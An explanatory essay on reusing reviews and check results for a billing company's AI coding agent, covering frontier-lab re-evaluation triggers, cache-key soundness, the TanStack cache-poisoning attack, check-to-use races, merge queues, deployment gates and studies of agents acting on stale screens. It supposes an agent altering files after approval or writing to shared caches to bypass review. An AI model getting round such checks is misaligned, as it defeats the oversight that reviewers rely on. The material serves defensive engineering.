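Developers' policies have often relied on the amount of computation used in training. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further tuning. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had increased at least fourfold, or when six months of tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last assessment. Both companies have since revised their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models and smaller updates with an unexpectedly large increase in capability, though the trigger for smaller updates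 depends on someone noticing the increase.

These early policies paired a measure of change with a time limit, which makes sense because the two fail in different ways. Compute is easy to count and available before any test has run, but it may not track the changes that matter.

Evidence from December 2026 suggests that raw compute is a poor guide to when a full review is due. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training, and that many used "considerably less". A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a trigger set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed models that pushed the frontier.

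Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A rule that counts only operations also misses gains from better algorithms, which can let a developer train a stronger model with the same raw compute.

Kaplan mainly discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that compute does not, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

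However, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as helpful and harmless assistants. Two models built on the same pretrained base have the same pretraining loss, even if one has since become much better at programming or lost some of its safeguards. Kaplan lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss and says that a complete system would have to compensate for them. The article is about slowing development at the frontier, but the gap matters at least as much for reusing evaluations, because an evaluation usually concerns the finished model.

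A large increase in compute or a large drop in loss is a good reason to evaluate a model again. But a small change in either does not show that the old results still apply, since a short round of additional training, a new tool or new instructions can change what a model does with very little additional compute.

### Triggers for the billing agent

For the billing company, the most useful trigger for a full review is that an assumption behind the last one no longer holds. Aviation rules apply the same trigger to certification. Boeing had its assumptions on file, but in separate documents, and JATR found no obvious mechanism for checking during development that they still held. The billing company should put its own assumptions in the approval record, where the next reviewer will see them.

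March's full review might have relied on these:

- The service tries each card once per purchase.
- All customers pay in US dollars.
- The agent can't change the account that receives the money.
- The agent runs on the same version of its AI model as in the company's tests.

For each assumption, the record should list the parts of the service that depend on it and name someone other than the author of the change to decide whether it still holds. If it no longer holds, those parts need a full review. If the company moves the agent to a new model, it can repeat its tests of the agent without reviewing the existing tax code again, because that code does not depend on which model the agent uses.

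The company will fail to write down some assumptions, as Ariane 5's engineers did, so it also needs a date by which a full review happens regardless. Six months is a guess, and the company should shorten the interval if full reviews keep finding serious problems that the incremental ones missed.

Tuesday's commit changes only a few lines, well under a limit of 50 changes or a third of the code. But it makes the service retry declined cards, which breaks the first assumption on the list. The payments reviewer should therefore examine everything that relied on a single attempt, including the tax calculation, receipts and refunds, before revision B ships.

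## Reusing stored check results

While the payments reviewer examines revision B, the company's test system selects which tests to run on it. Tuesday's commit didn't change the tax files, so if the cache key still matches, the system will return Monday's tax test result from its approval cache instead of rerunning the tests. Nobody checks the tests again, so the reliability of the result depends on the key and on the party that stored the result.

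### When two cases may share a key

A case consists of the code and everything else that the check can read. Two cases may share a key only if the check would give both the same verdict:

key(*x*) = key(*y*) ⇒ verdict(*x*) = verdict(*y*)

If every two cases with the same key would get the same verdict, the cache is sound, and a stored verdict is as good as a fresh one. A sound cache can still give different keys to two cases with the same verdict, and the system then runs a check it could have skipped.

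An unnecessary input in the cache key only wastes machine time. For example, if the key includes the commit message, correcting a typo in the message makes the system rerun every test. Leaving out a necessary input is worse, because the cache can return wrong results while appearing to work better. Suppose the system receives 100 test requests in a week, covering 20 versions of the code and 30 combinations of code and settings. If the key includes both, the system runs the tests 30 times and answers 70 requests from the cache. If the key omits the settings, it runs the tests 20 times and answers 80 requests from the cache. The ten extra hits are for combinations that nobody has tested. Most of these might have passed anyway, so the mistake is hard to notice, and a team that judges its cache by the hit rate would see an improvement.

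In practice, a cache key should include everything that could affect the check's verdict. An ideal key would differ between two cases only when their verdicts differ, but a team can't know whether they do without running the check on both. SLSA recommends that a build cache's key ideally cover all of the build's inputs, including the inputs to those inputs.

### A key for the billing service

| Part of the key | What it covers | What could go wrong without it |
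|---|---|---|
| Source | Digests of the tests and of all the code they use | A pass for old code counts for new code |
| Dependencies | Digests of the outside libraries actually installed | A library update changes the tax calculation |
| Configuration | Settings, tax rates and environment variables, including files shared with other services | The tests pass under settings that no longer apply |
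| Tool versions | The compiler, the test program and the operating system image | A new compiler treats the same code differently |
| Policy text | Digest of the review policy | A result that satisfied version 7 counts under version 8 |
| AI model, if an AI reviewer gave the verdict | The exact model version and its settings | An older model's approval counts as the new model's |
| Instructions, if an AI reviewer gave the verdict | The full prompt and any other material the reviewer reads | An approval survives a change in what the reviewer was told to look for |

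The system puts these parts into a canonical form and computes one digest as the key. It should also store a readable list of the parts with the result, because nobody can tell from the digest which compiler was used.

The right cache key depends on the check. Ordinary tests don't read the commit message, so the system can leave it out of the key, but an AI reviewer often reads it to learn what a change is for.

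### A stale pass without an attacker

Suppose the key for the tax tests covers every file in the tax folder, but the rounding rule is outside that folder, in a settings file that several services share.

| Day | What happens | Result for the tax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The shared file says to round half a cent up | The tests run and pass, and the system stores the pass |
| Wednesday | A colleague changes the rule to "round half to even" for the financial reports | Nothing runs, because the tax folder has not changed |
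| Thursday | The system checks revision B | The key matches Monday's, so the system returns the stored pass |

At 8.25%, the sales tax on a $10.00 purchase is 82.5 cents. Monday's rule rounds this to 83 cents, so the customer pays $10.83, as the test expects. Wednesday's rule rounds it to 82 cents, so the customer pays $10.82, and a fresh run of the test would have failed. The stored pass was correct for Monday's code and settings, but it did not cover the new rounding rule.

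Hsu explains in *Can You Trust Your Build Cache?* that build tools compute keys from the files developers list and any others the tool can infer. If the build reads a file outside both groups, editing that file does not change the key. Hsu's team examined several widely used open-source projects and found many cases where editing a file that went into the finished program left the key the same. Such errors are hard to trace because the source code is correct and nothing draws attention to the cache. Developers can spend hours searching correct code and then empty the entire cache, which also discards the valid results.

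The billing company can repair its key by adding the shared file. Monday's result will then no longer match, but the company still has to rerun the tax tests for anything it released after Wednesday's change. To find other omissions, it can record which files each test actually reads. Hsu's employer, Nx, sells a service that does this and can stop any task that reads a file outside its declared list. Tracking files does not reveal every input, because a test may also depend on the date or on a reply from another company's server.

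The company can also rerun a random sample of cache hits and compare the fresh verdicts with the stored ones. If 300 reruns produce no mismatch, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its hits are wrong. This works only if the check always gives the same answer for the same input.

### Checks that vary from run to run

SLSA's rules for secure build platforms require a build's output to be identical whether or not it uses the cache. A company can apply this rule to checks only if they are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same verdict. Many tests are deterministic, but some depend on chance events, such as which of two processes finishes first. A stored pass from one of these tests may be the result of luck, and the test could fail if it were run again on the same inputs.

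AI reviewers make the problem harder, because a model can approve a change in one run and object to it in the next, even when the key is unchanged. No key can then satisfy the condition as stated, since the case has no single verdict.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches a defect in 70% of its reviews. If the first review misses it and approves the code, the cache returns that approval every time the same code comes up. Without the cache, five further reviews would all miss the defect only about once in 400 times if their mistakes were independent. A model probably tends to repeat its mistakes, so fresh reviews would help less than this, but the cache removes their benefit entirely.

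Storing only approvals makes the problem worse. If the system automatically reruns the review after each rejection, the defective change has an 83% chance of getting at least one approval within five attempts, again assuming independent mistakes. The system should store rejections too, and rerun the review only after the code changes or a person decides to allow it.

Many models have a setting that reduces randomness. Using it makes the stored verdict a better prediction of the next one, but it does not make the verdict more accurate, so a reviewer that overlooks a defect will overlook it more consistently. If the key identifies the model only as "latest", old approvals will also still match after the supplier replaces the model.

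A stored AI verdict can still be useful if the company treats it as a record that, on Monday, this version of the model, with these instructions, reported no problems. That record stays accurate, and the company can decide how much to rely on it. For a documentation change, one such review may be enough. For the retry code, the company could store the results of several reviews, including any disagreement, and also have a person read the change.

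### Who may write to the cache

A complete key does not help if the wrong party can store results under it. When someone presents a file as revision A, the deployment system can check by recomputing the digest. But it can confirm a stored "pass" only by running the check again, so reusing the result means trusting whoever stored it.

VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, makes a similar distinction. A digest shows that the downloaded bytes are the ones requested, but an ordinary cache entry does not prove which trusted party produced the result. VirtusLab gives a release team three choices: limit who can write to the cache, rebuild everything in the trusted environment, or tell users that the guarantee is weaker. Signing the entries helps only to identify who produced them. As Hsu points out, it does not show that the cache key covered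 every input.

The usual solution is to separate caches by trust level. In the arrangement Hsu recommends, builds on protected branches read and write the shared cache. Builds for pull requests can read it, so they stay fast, but they write to a separate cache that protected branches never read. Release builds use no cache at all. For the billing company, this could mean:

| Job | Reads from | Writes to |
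|---|---|---|
| Tests on the agent's pull request | The shared cache and the pull request's own cache | The pull request's own cache |
| Tests on the main branch after merging | The shared cache | The shared cache |
| Building the program that will charge customers | No cache | No cache |

The company has to run some checks twice, once for the pull request and again after merging, but nothing the agent runs before review can produce a check result that is used for the main branch.

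### Expiry and revocation

A result from a deterministic check with a complete key would never go out of date. Expiry is a precaution against inputs that the company forgot to include in the key. In the rounding example, a one-day limit would have forced a fresh run on Thursday and exposed the error. A short limit loses much of the saving, so the limit should depend on the type of check. The company can reuse spelling results for months, but tests that contact outside services may need to run daily.

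Revocation deals with faults that someone discovers later. If the test program turns out to have skipped some tests without reporting it, the company has to withdraw every pass from the faulty version, which it can find using the readable list next to each result. It also has to withdraw results that depended on those passes and disable copies on developers' machines and other servers, because those servers could otherwise still return them.

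### How Zanzibar keeps old permissions off new content

Google's Zanzibar system, which decides who may see or edit items in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube, faces the problem of outdated copies on a large scale. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described the system in a 2019 paper, *Zanzibar*. At the time, it held more than two trillion permission entries, with copies in over 30 locations, and answered more than 10 million queries a second. Copies in distant data centers can be several seconds behind the original. Fetching the newest permissions for every query would be slow, and would fail whenever a distant data center was unreachable.

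In one of the paper's examples, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a shared document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new material. Google calls this the "new enemy" problem. The error comes from applying the old list, which was correct for the old content, to the new content.

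Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Charlie saves the new material, Drive asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar answers this question from the latest permissions.
2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a token with the time of those permissions. Drive saves the token together with the new material, in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other.
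3. When Bob tries to open the document, Drive sends the token with its query. Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the token.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the material, so every copy at least as recent as that save includes the removal. Most content is more than a few seconds old, and nearby servers can answer queries about it. Queries with tokens over ten seconds old were about 100 times as common as those with newer tokens.

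Zanzibar also caches the results of permission checks, and includes the permissions' timestamp in the cache key so that it never mixes results from different moments. With exact timestamps, almost no two queries would share a key, so Zanzibar rounds them up to a coarser step, such as one or ten seconds. Rounding down would raise the hit rate just as well, but could answer a query using permissions older than its token allows.

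The rules for interpreting permissions can change too. One example is a rule that anyone who can edit a document can also comment on it. Zanzibar uses one snapshot of these rules for each query, even if many servers work on the answer. Otherwise, a query could combine old and new rules and return an answer that neither version supports.

The token only limits how old the rules used in a check can be. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, a server may briefly let Bob read the old material, unless Drive sends a newer token. The billing company would have the same problem if it stored a token with each revision. Revision B dates from Tuesday, so its token would allow a check against Tuesday's rules, which still included version 7 of the policy. To apply Wednesday's version 8, the deployment system must require rules at least as recent as the deployment request.

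### The TanStack compromise

TanStack maintains open-source libraries for building web applications and publishes them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 harmful releases of 42 TanStack packages. According to SLSA's analysis, a less trusted job that an outsider could influence had affected a cache that the release job later used. All 84 releases carried valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

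The harmful code stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, while TanStack's monitoring raised no alarm. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have lasted much longer if the harmful code had not accidentally broken some tests. Both release runs ended in failure, but the packages were already public. SLSA suggests an alert for any package that comes from a failed run.

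Reviewing TanStack's source more carefully would not have helped, because the changes the maintainers had merged were unrelated to the attack. The release also included the contents of the cache, which their approval did not cover.

SLSA has separate levels for builds, which differ from its levels for source code. npm's built-in provenance meets Build Level 2. The main differences between that and Build Level 3 are:

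| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the build runs | On a hosted platform, not on a developer's own machine | The same |
| Separation between builds | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed by the platform, even within one project |
| Protection of provenance | The platform must have some control against tampering, of any strength | The build's own steps can't reach the signing key or alter the record, apart from naming the output and its digest |
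| Whom users have to trust | Each developer who can influence the build | The platform |

Level 2 is enough to expose an impostor who uploads a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. To reach Level 3, a platform must also enforce five isolation rules:

- A build can't access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
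- Two builds that run at the same time can't influence each other.
- A build can't affect the environment of a later one, so each starts in a fresh environment.
- A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- The platform can't open services that let outsiders influence a build, unless the provenance records those interactions.

SLSA found that the attack broke the rules on secrets, later builds and caches. It concluded that a platform meeting Level 3 would have prevented the cache from affecting the release.

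heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack, after emptying its caches, switched off all GitHub Actions caches, removed the setting that had let outside contributions run with the project's own privileges, and pinned the actions it used to fixed commits. Every build is slower without caches, but TanStack no longer has to decide which cache entries to trust.

GitHub fixed the platform in stages. On June 18, it announced safer defaults for privileged jobs that handle outside contributions. Projects can opt out, but the setting has a name that reviewers should easily notice (GitHub, 2026). A week later, GitHub announced that jobs outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). These jobs still run but don't save their results, so a project that wants those results in the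 cache has to create them in a more trusted job. In September, GitHub added a cache-mode setting that lets projects limit a job's cache access to what it needs (Gooding, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, 2026).

The June cache repair distinguishes outsiders from collaborators. An AI agent that can push to the main branch counts as a collaborator, and the jobs it starts there can still write to the shared cache. A company that trusts its agent less than its staff has to set its own limits on the agent's cache writes.

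### What the provenance certified

Two days after the attack, HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) described the packages as carrying valid Build Level 3 provenance and said signing had "worked exactly as designed, and that's the problem". CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* likewise said that the signal defenders rely on had worked, but "it just happened to be signing the attack". Both companies sell security products or services, but their criticism does not depend on that, because anyone who checked these packages for valid provenance would have accepted them.

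SLSA replied that the reports had the level wrong. The signatures were valid, but the platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. SLSA also argued that provenance never certifies intent, so it could not show whether TanStack meant to run the code that ran. Provenance records which platform built a package, from which source and with which settings, and these details were accurate for the TanStack releases. Even Level 3 guarantees only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

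SLSA is right about the level, but its claim that Level 3 would have stopped the attack is true almost by definition, because a platform that lets one build corrupt another's cache does not meet Level 3. In practice, it is hard to find out whether a platform meets it. If a security company could mistake Level 2 provenance for Level 3, we can hardly expect ordinary users to tell them apart. On GitHub, a project can work toward Level 3 by moving its build into a separate, reusable workflow, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* says that moving both the build and its attestation there meets the level. SLSA adds that users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

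SLSA also concedes much of the critics' practical point. A rule accepting only TanStack's usual repository and build platform would have passed all 84 releases. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted build, stricter rules about the resulting provenance can't undo the damage. Apart from monitoring, the main remedies are better isolation and having independent parties rebuild the package from source.

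Harmful packages with valid provenance kept appearing after GitHub's June repairs. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten such releases in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package in September. If the billing company lets its agent install outside packages, it should use provenance to confirm where a package came from and decide separately whether the code is safe to run.

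## Closing the gap between the check and the use

Even after the billing company has confirmed where code came from, the code can change before the company's system uses it. Suppose the deployment system computes the digest of a folder, finds that it matches revision A, and then builds the program from that folder. If the agent can write to the same folder, it may save another file there between the comparison and the build. The company would then ship code that nobody approved, even though the digest was correct and the approval was valid.

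Much of what programmers learned about the gap between check and use from programs that open files also applies to merging and deploying code and to agents that click on web pages.

### The file that changes behind its name

On Unix systems such as macOS and Linux, some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. For example, a printing program might be able to read every file on a shared machine. Before it opens a file for someone, it has to check whether that person is allowed to read it. In 1979, Unix gained an operation called `access` for this check. The program gives `access` a file name and, if the check succeeds, passes the same name to a separate operation, `open`.

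Each operation is atomic, meaning that nothing can happen halfway through it, but something can happen between the two. The file name may refer to a different file by the time the program calls `open`, in which case the program opens a file it never checked. A 1993 security advisory described this flaw in xterm, a terminal program, and the macOS and FreeBSD manuals later warned programmers never to use `access`.

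Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no program can reliably fix this by adding more checks, under three assumptions:

- The program can judge permission only from the file's name.
- No check also gives the program a fixed reference to the file it checked.
- An attacker can win every race, meaning that the attacker can always make a change between two of the program's steps.

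Under these assumptions, every check could run on a permitted file while every other step ran on a forbidden one, so the program would never detect an inconsistency. The proof also applies to resources other than files, as long as no single atomic operation can both check and acquire them.

Dean and Hu then relaxed the third assumption. In their proposed fix, the program checks and opens the file *k* more times and confirms that it gets the same file each time. An attacker has to win at least 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each one with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability of about *p*²ᵏ⁺¹. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, that is one in ten million.

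A year later, a paper with the same main title by Borisov, Johnson and colleagues reported an attack that defeated this fix with very high probability. They also defeated a stronger version that used more randomness, and concluded that privileged programs must never use `access`. The formula was correct, but the fix offers little protection if the attacker can be almost certain of winning each race. With *p* = 0.99, the attacker wins all seven races 93% of the time. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke another probabilistic defense and advised programmers to use provably secure methods.

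Shortening the gap between the check and the use helps against accidental changes, because their timing is unrelated to the check and fewer of them will fall within a shorter gap. But a short gap may be no safer than a long one against an adversary who can influence the timing.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it means for a file | Where it is impossible or costly |
|---|---|---|
| Make the check and the use one operation | The operating system opens the file only if the user may read it | The platform has to offer such an operation, and most websites do not |
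| Hold a fixed reference | The program opens the file once and then works with the open file, not its name | The reference fixes which file the program uses, but somebody may still edit that file |
| Copy the item first | The program copies the file to storage the author can't change, then checks and uses the copy | Large copies take time and space, and a copy of a price or an account balance soon goes out of date |
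| Lock the item | Nobody else can change the file until the program has finished | Everyone else has to wait, and the lock fails if some programs can ignore it |
| Recheck at use and refuse on a mismatch | The program compares the file with the approved digest just before using it | A short gap remains, and an item that changes often leads to repeated refusals |

For the file problem, Dean and Hu considered the simplest complete solution to be a new option for `open` that would make the operating system apply the user's own permissions while opening the file. However, only the makers of the operating system could add it. A program can also start a helper that gives up its extra privileges, opens the file and hands back the open file. This works on existing systems, but starting a helper is relatively slow, and the rules for giving up privileges vary between systems.

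Copying suits the billing company's source code because it is small. The deployment system should copy the files into storage that the agent can't write to, compute the digest of the copy, and build from the copy. If the system instead checks the agent's folder and then copies it, the files can change between those two steps.

Rechecking is strongest when the comparison happens in the same operation as the use. For example, a person or agent can tell Git to update a branch only if it still points to a specified revision. If someone else has merged a change in the meantime, Git rejects the update, and the person or agent has to look at the new state before trying again.

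### Changes that pass separately and fail together

An approved change can stop working even if nobody edits it. Suppose the agent's tax fix calls a function named `round_total`. While the fix waits for approval, a colleague renames that function and updates every call to it in the main branch. The tax fix isn't there yet, so it still calls the old name. Both changes passed their tests, and Git can combine them without reporting a conflict because they edit different lines. The combined program fails when it tries to calculate tax.

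Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, measured how often this happened at the ride-hailing company Uber. They counted a "real conflict" when the earlier changes worked together and the newest change worked alone, but combining them all broke the main branch. Among changes that touched the same logical parts of the code, the chance of a real conflict was 5% with two concurrent changes and 40% with 16.

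The age of a change also mattered. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured age by how far the developer's starting version had fallen behind the main branch by the time of submission. Changes one to ten hours behind had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch. In one week before Uber introduced its solution, the main branch for its iPhone apps passed all its checks only 52% of the time.

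These figures come from very large repositories with many developers, so the billing company should expect lower rates. Suppose 24 other changes land after the tests on the tax fix, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of conflicting with it. The chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.995²⁴ ≈ 11%.

If an agent triples the number of changes to 72, the chance rises to about 30%.

Real conflicts are rarely independent. Several of the 24 changes might edit the same payment library, so if one conflicts with the tax fix, the others probably do too. If each change still has a 0.5% chance of conflict, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one conflict. That chance falls to 0.5% if either all 24 changes conflict or none do, and rises to 24 × 0.5% = 12% if no two conflicts occur together. The 11% estimate, which assumes independence, can therefore be far too high but only slightly too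 low.

Uber's figures are consistent with some clustering of conflicts. If each earlier change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the newest one, 16 concurrent changes would produce a conflict about 54% of the time, compared with the measured 40%. The lower rate could also arise because the changes in larger groups differ from those in pairs.

The result depends more on the 0.5% figure than on the independence assumption. At 2% per change, the chance of a conflict among 24 changes would be 38%. The calculation also leaves out cases where the tax fix works with each later change separately but fails with two of them together.

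### How a merge queue tests what will land

A merge queue avoids relying on such estimates by testing the combination itself. Let *H* be the current main branch, and suppose *C₁* and *C₂* are waiting in that order:

1. The queue combines *H* with *C₁* and runs the tests.
2. If they pass, *C₁* lands, and the main branch becomes the combination that the queue just tested.
3. The queue then tests *C₂* on top of that new main branch. If *C₁* failed, it tests *C₂* on top of *H* instead.

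The queue acts as a lock because nothing else may enter the main branch between a test and the merge that relies on it. If 1,000 changes arrive in a day and each takes 30 minutes to test, the last one waits more than 20 days. At 30 minutes each, the billing company's 24 changes need only 12 hours of testing, which a simple queue can spread over several days.

Larger companies need to test several combinations at once. While the tests for *H* + *C₁* are still running, a queue can start testing *H* + *C₁* + *C₂* on the assumption that *C₁* will pass. If *C₁* fails, that work is wasted. Testing every possible outcome avoids the wait, but *n* waiting changes can require 2ⁿ − 1 builds, of which only *n* turn out to be needed. Ten changes, for example, can require 1,023 builds.

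Uber's SubmitQueue uses a statistical model to predict which builds it will need. It also identifies changes that affect separate parts of the code, so that they can land in parallel. It gets the parts and their dependencies from the build system, so a dependency not recorded there could let two conflicting changes through. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues reported that Uber's main branches had passed all their checks since SubmitQueue launched.

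*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Uber's engineers, describes the problems that remained with SubmitQueue. The system was stopping an estimated 40% to 65% of builds before they finished, because newer builds looked more useful. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones. SubmitQueue can let a small change go first if the small change gets the same test result with and without the large one ahead of it, but SubmitQueue often hadn't run both tests in time.

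The engineers added predictions of how long each build would take and stopped running builds that the system was unlikely to need. Across Uber's three largest repositories, builds per change fell by about 53% and processor time by 44%. The waiting time that 95% of changes stay within fell by 37%. In the repository for Go code, it fell from about 34 minutes to 19. These are before-and-after comparisons over 21 weeks, so other changes at Uber may have contributed. They still suggest that a company can test exact combinations without making everyone wait much longer.

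According to Juloori and colleagues, the merge queues from GitHub and GitLab also run tests in parallel, but on the assumption that every earlier change will pass. When one fails, the changes behind it have to be retested. This retesting is a bigger problem for a team whose agents submit many changes that fail.

A merge queue repeats the tests but not the human review. The developer who approved the tax fix read it against an older main branch, so the combined code may be merged without anyone having read it. A setting that dismisses approvals when the base branch changes can send the combined code back to a reviewer, but it also leads to more repeat reviews.

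The queue also catches only the problems its tests measure. Before one launch of Uber's app for riders, hundreds of changes had passed their tests individually and landed within minutes. Together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent hours finding the few responsible. Testing the exact combination would have exposed the problem only if the tests had required a minimum speed.

### Checking again at launch

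After the merge, the company still has to make sure that its servers run the approved program. A deployment gate compares the program about to launch with the approved one at the last practical moment and blocks the launch if they don't match.

As of May 2024, Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes such a gate for Borg, the system that starts and manages programs in Google's data centers. Google's build system produces signed provenance for each program, including the digests of the finished files. Before Borg starts a program, Binary Authorization checks whether it meets the rules for its service. By default, the code must come from the official repository, where most changes need a reviewer other than the author.

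If the check fails, Borg doesn't give the program the credentials it needs to reach other services. Permission to start programs is therefore not enough to run unreviewed code as a protected service. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) confirm that Google was still using Binary Authorization in November 2025.

The gate also covers configuration, including the program's startup options. At the billing company, an approved program might read the number of card retries from such an option. If someone raised the number from one to five, the program's digest would stay the same, so a gate that compared only that digest would let the new behavior through. Google sends these settings through the same review as code. Changes to a service's gate rules need review too.

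Gates need exceptions, because a company may have to repair a broken service before anyone can review the fix. Google lets staff override the gate in an emergency if they give a reason. The system records a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser rules. Google uses other controls for some work that doesn't suit review before every launch, such as rapid experiments with machine learning code.

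Companies outside Google often run their programs on Kubernetes, an open-source system similar to Borg. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that Kubernetes does not by itself check who built or signed a program. When given the address of a container image (a program packaged with the files it needs), Kubernetes fetches and runs whatever is there, even if someone has replaced the image since the review. Block added a step that checks the image's signatures and attestations before Kubernetes accepts it.

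A gate like this can recreate the old file problem. If it looks up `billing:latest`, approves the image it finds, and lets a server look up `billing:latest` again, the server may fetch a different image. The gate should pass on the digest of the image it checked, so that the server can fetch only that image.

### Agents that act on an old view

AI agents often check something with one tool and act on it with another, and they take seconds in between to decide what to do. An agent might read an invoice and then pay it, or check that a meeting room is free and then book it. Rashidi's survey found only two papers about this gap.

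One of them is Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, which introduced a set of 66 tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. The tasks involve banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. By examining the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, Lilienthal and Hong judged that 56 of them contained a possible check-to-use gap. They then tested three defenses with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024:

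- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans with a gap reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls** for risky pairs detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, and only 14% of those the agent planned itself. The monitor judged pairs from the tools' descriptions, without knowing what the user wanted.
- **Fusing two tools into one** let the second call follow the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

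With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the improvement is about three tasks. A run counted as vulnerable if it contained a sequence of calls that a change could have disrupted, even if nothing went wrong and no attack succeeded. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable, so it is a poor estimate of how often agents are exposed.

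The clearer result is that combining the defenses shortened the gap by 95%, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, which should prevent many accidental errors. Some gap remains, so the fused tool is not fully atomic. Fusing also works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two calls. For example, a program can check whether a room is free, but it may need the model to judge whether an email agrees to a new price.

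Newer studies found that the gap is common in agents that use web browsers. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten sometimes failed because the page had changed between the agent's observation and its action. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads over the spot the agent is about to click, and the click opens the advertisement.

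Seven of the agents failed under all three kinds of change in the study: moved or covered items, new values, and expired codes or sessions. The other three avoided the errors from moved items because they referred to a particular button in the page's structure instead of a position on the screen. If the button had gone, the action usually failed without clicking something else. But this reference didn't help when the button stayed and its meaning changed. An agent told to buy an item for at most $600 might see a price of $500 and click "Buy" after the price had risen to $700.

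Jiang and colleagues added a recheck to one agent. A monitor records relevant changes to the page while the agent decides what to do, and if there are any, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. Page changes caused errors in all 14 cases without the recheck, and caused none in ten runs of each case with it. A warning in the agent's instructions, which gives the agent no newer information, made no measurable difference. This fits the weak effect of rewriting requests in TOCTOU-Bench.

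The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with an assumed planning time of ten seconds. However, the error count alone does not measure how useful the protected agent is, because a system that canceled every action would also make no errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause unnecessary stops.

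*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a whole desktop, where more than three seconds can pass between the screenshot and the click. Comparing the entire screen catches large changes but can raise false alarms over small animations. Comparing only the area around the target avoids many of these false alarms but misses changes elsewhere. The proposed recheck therefore combines several comparisons.

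Such errors can also occur without old observations. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 26.3% of the failures studied came from tools that gave the agent screen information that was out of date, nonexistent or not tied to the right item. A recheck for recent changes helps with the last two only if it also confirms that the intended item exists.

After a recheck fails, the obvious next step is to have the agent look again and decide again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, found that this can make matters worse. In one of their tests, an agent had to click a balloon moving across the screen. They compared three responses, with 100 trials each:

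| What happened on the screen | Keep the original action | Decide again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon jumped once and then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

The numbers are counts of successful trials. Deciding again added up to 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon kept moving, so the new decision was out of date too. Deciding again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still.

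Updating only the position took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each task. A position update also can't help when the right action has changed. In another of their tests, a trading signal reversed while the agent was deciding, so the agent had to decide again.

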